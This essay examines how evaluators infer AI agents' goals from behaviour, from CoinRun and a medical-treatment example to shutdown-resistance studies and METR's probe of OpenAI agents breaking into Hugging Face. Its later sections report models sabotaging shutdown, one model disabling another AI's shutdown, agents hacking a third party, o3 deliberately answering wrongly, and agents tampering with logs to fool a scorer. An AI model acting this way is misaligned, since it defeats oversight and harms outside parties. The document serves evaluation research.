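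Seeing the agent collect the coin is only weak evidence that the coin is its goal, because an agent that runs right will often hit a coin that lies in its way. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from skill at avoiding lava and monsters. Suppose that an agent whose goal is the coin would get it 95% of the time, that an agent that only runs right would get it 59.13% of the time, and that both explanations start out equally likely. One success then raises the probability that the coin is the goal to only 62%, while one miss lowers it to 11%.

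When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent was much more likely to go for it in new positions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. An evaluator can therefore trust an inferred goal more if training included environments where that goal and its alternatives called for different behaviour.

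An agent may keep pursuing a substitute goal even when it no longer perfectly matches the intended one. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. In another game, agents earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each one. They trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When they were then given levels with twice as many keys as chests, they routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

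### An optimal agent can still be unpredictable

In CoinRun, the observer had the goal wrong, but Bellot and colleagues show that prediction can fail even when the observer has it right. They consider an agent that always chooses what it expects to be best and accurately predicts the results of each choice in its training environment. The observer knows the agent's goal and has unlimited data about what happens after every choice, but can't see the agent's internal model of why those results occur.

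Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and aims for as many recoveries as possible. Recovery also depends on blood pressure. Their equations imply these results in the training environment:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Recover with treatment 0 | Recover with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 40% | 1 in 2 | All |
| Unhealthy | 60% | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

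Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients overall and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Suppose the hospital then uses the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them healthy blood pressure. We can't predict from the first row of the table that the AI will choose treatment 1 again, because people whose blood pressure is naturally healthy may differ from the others in fitness or habits, which the drug doesn't change. Nobody has yet seen how the 60% of patients without naturally healthy blood pressure respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is healthy.

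The AI's internal model must include some cure rates for patients on the second drug, but the table allows very different ones. Two models fit the table exactly. In the first, treatment 1 would cure 80% of these patients and treatment 0 would cure 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would cure 40% and treatment 0 would cure 80%. AIs with these models would behave identically until the second drug arrives, when the first would stay with treatment 1 and the second would switch to treatment 0.

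Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out that an agent will make a particular choice after someone fixes a variable, such as blood pressure, at a set value. Some other choice must do better in its worst case than this choice does in its best case. The worst case counts every situation in which the variable had a different value during training as a failure, and the best case counts them all as successes. If no other choice meets this condition, some internal model that fits all the data would lead the agent to make this choice.

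In the example, treatment 1 is certain to cure the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already healthy, and might cure anywhere from none to all of the rest, so its success rate lies between 40% and 100%. By the same reasoning, the rate for treatment 0 lies between 20% and 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of the training patients had had healthy blood pressure, with the same recovery rates in each row, treatment 1 would have cured at least 90% and treatment 0 at most 55%. The observer could then have been sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. Prediction is safer when the new situation was already common in training, and in this example the observer can be sure of the AI's choice only when more than two thirds of the training patients have healthy blood pressure.

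Further results show that the observer can predict less when it knows less about the AI. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the observer can't rule out any choice. If the AI's beliefs are only roughly accurate, or it ignores small differences between choices, ruling a choice out takes stronger evidence. If the AI is pursuing a substitute for the stated goal, as the coin agent does, the observer can't predict anything without an assumption about how closely the two goals are related.

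Some questions about an agent's motives cannot be answered from its behaviour alone. Bellot and colleagues consider a definition on which a decision is fair if, according to the agent's own model, the person affected would have fared equally well as a member of a different group. They prove that behaviour can never show that an agent considers its decisions unfair in this sense, nor that it considers them fair or even close to fair.

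These are limits on certainty, and they allow for every internal model that fits the data, including some that no training process is likely to produce. An observer who knows some of the causal relationships involved can rule out some of these models. For instance, a doctor may know that blood pressure affects recovery in much the same way for everyone, but that knowledge comes from medicine rather than from watching the AI.

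### Choosing the environments

If behaviour in one environment fits too many goals, an evaluator can put the agent in another. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity this can remove. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what an optimal agent does, so there is no need to resolve that ambiguity. No experiment can exclude a reward function that is the same everywhere. Experiments can remove the remaining ambiguity, which arises because the environment never forces the agent to choose between the relevant outcomes.

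Observing an agent in each environment rules out the reward functions under which its behaviour there wouldn't have been optimal. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely decide where each action leads can recover the reward function as fully as is theoretically possible from a small (logarithmic) number of well-chosen environments.

We can measure how much an agent values an outcome from only a few choices if we control the options. Suppose we know the agent's best and worst outcomes, and set their values at 1 and 0. To find the value of a third outcome, we offer the agent a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability 0.5 and the worst otherwise. If the agent takes the certain outcome, that outcome's value is at least 0.5, and the next gamble can offer the best outcome with probability 0.75. Each choice halves the range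 of possible values, so ten choices locate the value to within 0.001. Watching the agent in a single unchanging environment might never reveal the value.

Few experimenters can redesign an environment so freely. Amin and Singh show that when the set of environments is fixed, choosing the one expected to give the most new information at each step does nearly as well as the best possible selection. A later paper, *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also studies a learner that chooses the environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) has a system act for the same person in a series of tasks, and divides the reward into a part specific to each task and a part that stays the same for that person across tasks. An evaluator looking for an objective that an AI system brings to every task would want to infer the second part.

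For the coin agent, the most informative level would put the coin to the left of the starting point, where an agent that always runs right would never touch it by accident. But the agent may never have learned to run left, in which case it would miss the coin even if the coin were its goal. The evaluator would first have to check that the agent could run left, separating ability from goal as Everitt and colleagues attempted to do. In the medical case, the evaluator could give the AI simulated patients who take the second drug and see which treatment it chooses. That would settle the question without identifying the AI's internal model, but only for the change the evaluator had thought to test.

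Amin and Singh's guarantee also requires the agent to be optimal and to have the same reward function in every environment. Language-model agents probably don't meet this condition, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Carelessness or habit may lead an agent to choose wrongly between a certain outcome and a gamble, and halving the range based on that single choice would then permanently exclude the true value. Repeating each choice would protect against carelessness but not against habits.

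Rajcic and Søgaard would watch how systems behave in realistic simulations, looking for features such as persistence, rather than try to identify their goals. This avoids listing goals in advance. But they acknowledge that the simulations would have to resemble how people use the systems, which keeps changing.

A behavioural test of an agent's goal also depends on the agent acting as it would in real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves differently when tested, an experiment may correctly identify the goal it pursues in tests without showing which goal it pursues in real use.

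## How do evaluators misread the objectives of AI systems?

An AI system can do harm by accident, and a system with a harmful aim can fail to achieve it. For this reason, Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that a harmful outcome can't by itself show that a system was misaligned, that is, that its aims or behaviour departed from what people intended. An evaluator who judges by outcomes can mistake an accident for a hidden aim, or conclude that a system is harmless when it was only too clumsy to do harm. The evaluator may also leave the real aim off the list of candidate goals, as someone watching the CoinRun agent would if they considered only goals that involve the coin.

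### Were the models avoiding shutdown or finishing their work?

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. According to Palisade's first report, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs in which it had no instruction to allow it. Palisade then added that instruction, in increasingly clear wording. OpenAI's models resisted less often, but they still often resisted when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction.

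Palisade said that there were no "robust explanations" for why models sometimes resist shutdown, in a statement quoted in The Week's *AI models may be developing a 'survival drive'*. This resistance is easy to interpret as a desire to stay switched on. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* was less cautious than Palisade and presented the findings as a claim that models may be developing a "survival drive".

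A model whose only goal was to finish the maths would also have had to avoid being shut down. Self-preservation and finishing the maths require the same behaviour in this test, so repeating it can't show which goal the model had. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the company's interpretability team changed the test to find out which explanation was better.

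In the team's version, the model had to keep asking for problems until it was told it was done, and only then submit its answers. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would trigger a shutdown, so a model that obeyed would never get to submit anything. The team counted a run as compliant only if the model made that request immediately. This is stricter than Palisade's measure, which counted only successful sabotage as resistance. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs per condition, were:

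| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance that it must comply with a shutdown notice | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Told the same, and that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

In the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, with samples of 500.

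The last condition is the most informative. Shutdown is just as final after the maths as before it, so a model that strongly wanted to stay on should still have resisted, while a model that wanted to finish its work had no reason to. The clearer instructions are weaker evidence, because a model could want to stay on and still obey a direct order. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

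The model's written reasoning supports the same explanation. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it always wrote that it needed to finish its main task or avoid losing its progress. It also wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of the non-compliant runs without the warning and 89% of those with it. Some of the resistance may therefore have come from mistaking the notice for a puzzle to solve, rather than from a wish to survive or simply to finish the maths.

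One reader objected that the result is still worrying because the model worked out that staying on would help it reach its goal, as it would for almost any goal, and explicit orders only outweighed that reasoning. A member of the team replied that needing to stay on for the current task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation acquired in training. The team member argued that the need to finish the task explains all the results, though they don't rule out the general tendency as well. The two sides disagree about how widely the behaviour would occur, but both would expect a model with unfinished work and unclear orders to resist shutdown.

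### Palisade's reply and later results

Palisade argued, according to Live Science, that ambiguous instructions couldn't fully explain the models' resistance to shutdown. When Palisade made the instructions stricter, resistance by xAI's Grok 4 rose from 93% to 97%. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026), Palisade's journal paper, reports that some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than in the user's message.

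The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own setup and found that they worked less well than the team's own prompts, which it took as further evidence that wording matters. That inference is reasonable, but if every instruction that a model disobeys counts as ambiguous, no result could count against ambiguity as the explanation.

Asking for the shutdown after the work is finished avoids this problem, because it removes the conflict without relying on a particular wording. The DeepMind team didn't test this on Grok 4, so that model's 97% is harder to explain. The title of Palisade's paper gives incomplete tasks as the cause, which is closer to the DeepMind explanation than to a survival drive.

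A commenter on *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggested another motive for the resistance. Developers train reasoning models on automatically graded tasks, so the models may act as if an unseen grader will score everything they do. If so, telling a model that it will lose points for resisting shutdown should stop the resistance, even if an ordinary instruction doesn't.

Later experiments have had mixed results. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), another Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared once prompts stopped emphasising the model's goal. The team added that businesses almost never use such language in real prompts. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz said their prompts contained no such language either, but they found that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of another AI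 model in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of working well together.

That result may reflect loyalty to the model facing shutdown, or the model being tested may have been playing the role that a story about a friendly colleague seemed to suggest. A prompt that stressed finishing the task can't explain the result. Nor is the result direct evidence of self-preservation, since the shutdown threatened a different model.

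### Failed attempts that look harmless

Evaluators can also be too trusting. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from 2025 in which o3 looked for a leaked solution to its task and didn't find it. Someone who saw only the final score would have recorded an ordinary failure. In another case, o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore get some wrong on purpose. Such answers would look the same as a lack of knowledge, and an ability-adjusted score could also miss them if the model held back throughout.

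An agent's failed attempt is still evidence of its aim, even if the failure suggests that it lacks ability. Suppose an agent tries to cheat in half its runs but succeeds in only 2% of its attempts. It then cheats successfully in 1% of runs, and an evaluator who checks only outcomes has a 37% chance of seeing no cheating in 100 runs. An evaluator who can recognise attempts in the logs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing none in ten runs. If the agent later becomes more skilled, it will cheat successfully more often although its aim hasn't changed, which will surprise the evaluator who checked only outcomes.

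### What did OpenAI's agents want from Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The original explanation, given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored.

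The break-in fits both explanations, because records of other attempts at the test could contain solutions as well as clues about the scoring. But the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of starting to communicate with each other, well before the break-in. They didn't use those answers because they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible to solve that way, and they were often right, since ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited as intended.

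The agents were wrong about the scorer. METR understands that OpenAI hadn't included this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. A recogniser given the real rules would have rated days of further work as very inefficient for an agent trying to pass, and might have ruled that goal out. The work makes sense only given the agents' mistaken belief, which their actions alone didn't reveal.

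METR learned of the belief from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. Investigators also had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 of OpenAI's agents that joined the break-in during its busiest hour. Of the 100 agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. When the labelling agents had to choose a main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

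The counts for the two motives, 97 and 89, are close, so the judgement depends largely on the choice of a main motive and on the fact that the agents already had answers. If the labelling agents had mislabelled 15 of the roughly 60 scorer cases, and the agents in those cases were really after solutions or records, the two groups would have been equal. METR didn't have time to check the labels closely and says that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want records of other attempts for the solutions, for clues about the scorer, or for both.

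Many agents didn't have a definite plan either, and often joined hoping to find something useful to share. A recogniser built on the assumption that each step serves a particular goal could give results here as falsely confident as those the standard formulas give on wandering paths.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which labelled the reasons, was also one of the models involved in the break-in, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This could make the behaviour sound more innocent than it was, but it is less clear that the model would favour one motive over the other, since both involve cheating.

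A more serious limitation is that the investigators couldn't use the internal OpenAI model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't test whether new copies of it would lose interest in Hugging Face after having the scoring explained to them. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised this lack of access, the investigation's narrow date range, and OpenAI's power to redact the report. METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it.

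The evidence is therefore strong that nearly all these agents were interested in the scoring, but weaker that this interest was any particular agent's main motive. There is also fairly strong evidence that they hadn't misunderstood their instructions. In a sample of transcripts, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and METR found none that had decided the break-in was part of the task. In the shutdown tests, similar evidence had suggested that the agents were confused.

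METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had likewise concluded that, in earlier cases of cheating, AI models knew they were going against what users wanted and did it anyway.

At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases METR saw, their reasoning about this was always directed at fooling the automated scorer. Without that reasoning, an evaluator could easily infer that the agents were trying to hide from people. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans.

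An agent's account of its motives can be incomplete or false. However, these agents seemed to assume that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning, so they are less likely to have written it to impress the scorer.

### An aim that nobody had listed

Some agents in the same incident did things that can't be explained as attempts to solve their task or to cheat on it. They risked their own chance of passing, or ended their runs early, to get information for the other agents. One hesitated because it had a large budget left, then decided that its own chances might already be close to zero and that the sacrifice was rational.

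Judged by its own score, an agent that exits early has failed, so an evaluator who considered only two possible objectives, solving the task and cheating on it, would have had to treat the exit as a mistake. But the agents' reasoning often mentioned helping their peers or the collective, although some had also been under pressure from other agents. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain the behaviour, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover that question.

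The same problem can arise with an agent working alone, as when GPT-OSS-20B fetched a useless key on its way to the goal.

### Separating scheming from malfunction

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for troubling behaviour by AI systems outside the laboratory. They collected more than 183,000 transcripts of people's interactions with these systems from posts on X and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026.

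Shaffer Shane and colleagues define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, which excludes simple malfunctions. A coding agent that deletes the wrong folder because of a bug has acted against the user's wishes, but it has concealed nothing and wasn't pursuing a goal of its own. They do count agents that acted covertly to get round safeguards against deleting files because the safeguards blocked their objective.

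But the 698 incidents are "scheming-related", a broader category that also includes behaviour that is only covert or only misaligned. The researchers count a single action against the user's intentions or company policy as a type of misalignment, though it could be a mistake. To be included, an incident had to score at least 5 out of 9 for clarity of evidence. The total is therefore better read as a count of episodes that deserve investigation than as a count of AI systems with hidden goals.

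Even covert behavior can be hard to tell from error. An agent that falsely reports that its code passed every test may be deceiving the user or may have misread the results. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call a false statement strategic deception only if it serves a misaligned goal. The evaluator therefore has to infer the goal before deciding whether the statement was strategic deception, and can't use the deception as independent evidence of the goal.

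Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so greater public interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. People may also have been using AI agents more. Neither figure measures the share of interactions that went wrong.

### Anecdotes and the cost of waiting

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticise research on AI scheming by comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, the ape researchers were too quick to see human traits in the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and never developed a strong theory of what they were testing. They warn researchers who study scheming against the same faults.

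A striking transcript can be misleading if nobody knows how many unremarkable ones the researchers read before finding it. Suppose that, by chance, a model produces something that looks like sabotage in one run out of 1,000. A researcher who reads 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of finding at least one example. The example would be real, but it wouldn't show how often the model behaves this way or why. To learn why, the researcher needs a comparison such as the DeepMind team's test with the shutdown moved to the end.

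Shaffer Shane and colleagues discuss similar criticisms, including that experimenters may design situations that encourage bad behaviour and may show what a model can do when prompted rather than what it tends to do. Collecting transcripts from ordinary use helps because no experimenter set up the situation, but it still relies on anecdotes, since people are more likely to post the conversations that alarmed them.

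Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that the behaviours seen so far warrant serious attention despite these limitations, because the consequences could be catastrophic as more capable models come into wider use. If failing to stop a scheming agent would do 20 times as much harm as restricting a harmless one, restriction would be justified whenever the probability of scheming exceeded 1 in 21, or about 5%. A probability of 10% would therefore be enough to restrict the agent, but not to tell the public that it was scheming.

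Kirgis and colleagues likewise argue that the standard of proof should depend on what the analysis is for. A few confirmed incidents may be enough for safety monitoring, where the priority is to avoid missing any. In the shutdown dispute, a developer can prevent models from interfering with the shutdown mechanism without first deciding whether a survival drive or an unfinished task explains the behavior. The explanation matters more when choosing a lasting remedy, because clearer instructions might fix confusion but not a general drive for self-preservation.

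### How evaluators can check their inferences

Evaluators should state what they assume about how the agent chooses its actions, because the assumption may determine the result. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that has an even chance of being misaligned. Assuming a misaligned assistant would write vulnerable code in 1% of tasks, whether or not it was being tested, passing 1,000 tests reduces the odds that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000.

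An agent that knows it is being watched may act to mislead the evaluator. Like carelessness or habit, this violates the evaluator's assumption about how the agent chooses its actions, but it does so in a different way. Suppose an assistant is initially as likely to be misaligned as not, and one in ten misaligned assistants would behave perfectly in every test. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that this assistant is misaligned would be about 9%. The same results would give a different probability if the evaluator assumed a different proportion, and writing the assumption down lets someone else question it.

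An evaluator's hypotheses should include error and at least one goal besides the suspected one. Suppose an evaluator who sees a model sabotage its shutdown had given a 10% prior probability to a survival drive and 90% to ordinary obedience. If a model with a survival drive would sabotage the shutdown 80% of the time and an obedient model would do so by mistake 1% of the time, the probability of a survival drive rises to about 90%. Now suppose the evaluator had instead given 10% to a survival drive, 30% to a determination to finish the task, and 60% to obedience. If a model determined to finish its task would also sabotage the shutdown 80% of the time, the probability of a survival drive would rise to only about 25%.

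Errors in the test can also mislead evaluators. Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of τ-Bench Airline, a customer service benchmark, and found that it had understated agents' reliability by nearly 50% because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks. They measured reliability by how often an agent solved the same task in all five attempts. An evaluator who blamed the agents for every failure would have underestimated their abilities, and might have looked for a motive behind failures that the test had caused.

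Recording what the user or developer intended also helps evaluators, provided they do it before they see the outcome. Großmann warns that intentions are easy to reconstruct afterwards, which lets evaluators call almost any harmful result unintended and makes misalignment a catch-all explanation for failure.

After writing down the hypotheses, the evaluator can look for a situation where they predict different behaviour, as the DeepMind team did by moving the shutdown to the end. One variation may not be enough, because the two later sets of experiments without goal-emphasising prompts gave very different results.

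Evaluators can use logs to decide which hypotheses to add and which situations to try. In the logs, Gemini expressed concern about losing its progress and OpenAI's agents expressed concern about how they would be scored, which an observer could hardly have learned from the outcomes. But reading logs takes a lot of work. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse one week's activity, and the AI agents it relied on made errors that went unnoticed for some time. When the harm is rare and easy to confirm, such as a deleted database, Kirgis and colleagues suggest that evaluators flag any case that might qualify and then check each one by hand.

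The DeepMind team also tested the explanation it had read in Gemini's reasoning, which suggested that Gemini was putting the maths first. When the team told it that shutdown came first, it stopped resisting. If the stated reason hadn't been driving the behaviour, removing it would probably have made little difference. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could read the agents' reasons but couldn't change them, which is the main reason to be less confident in their judgement of motive.
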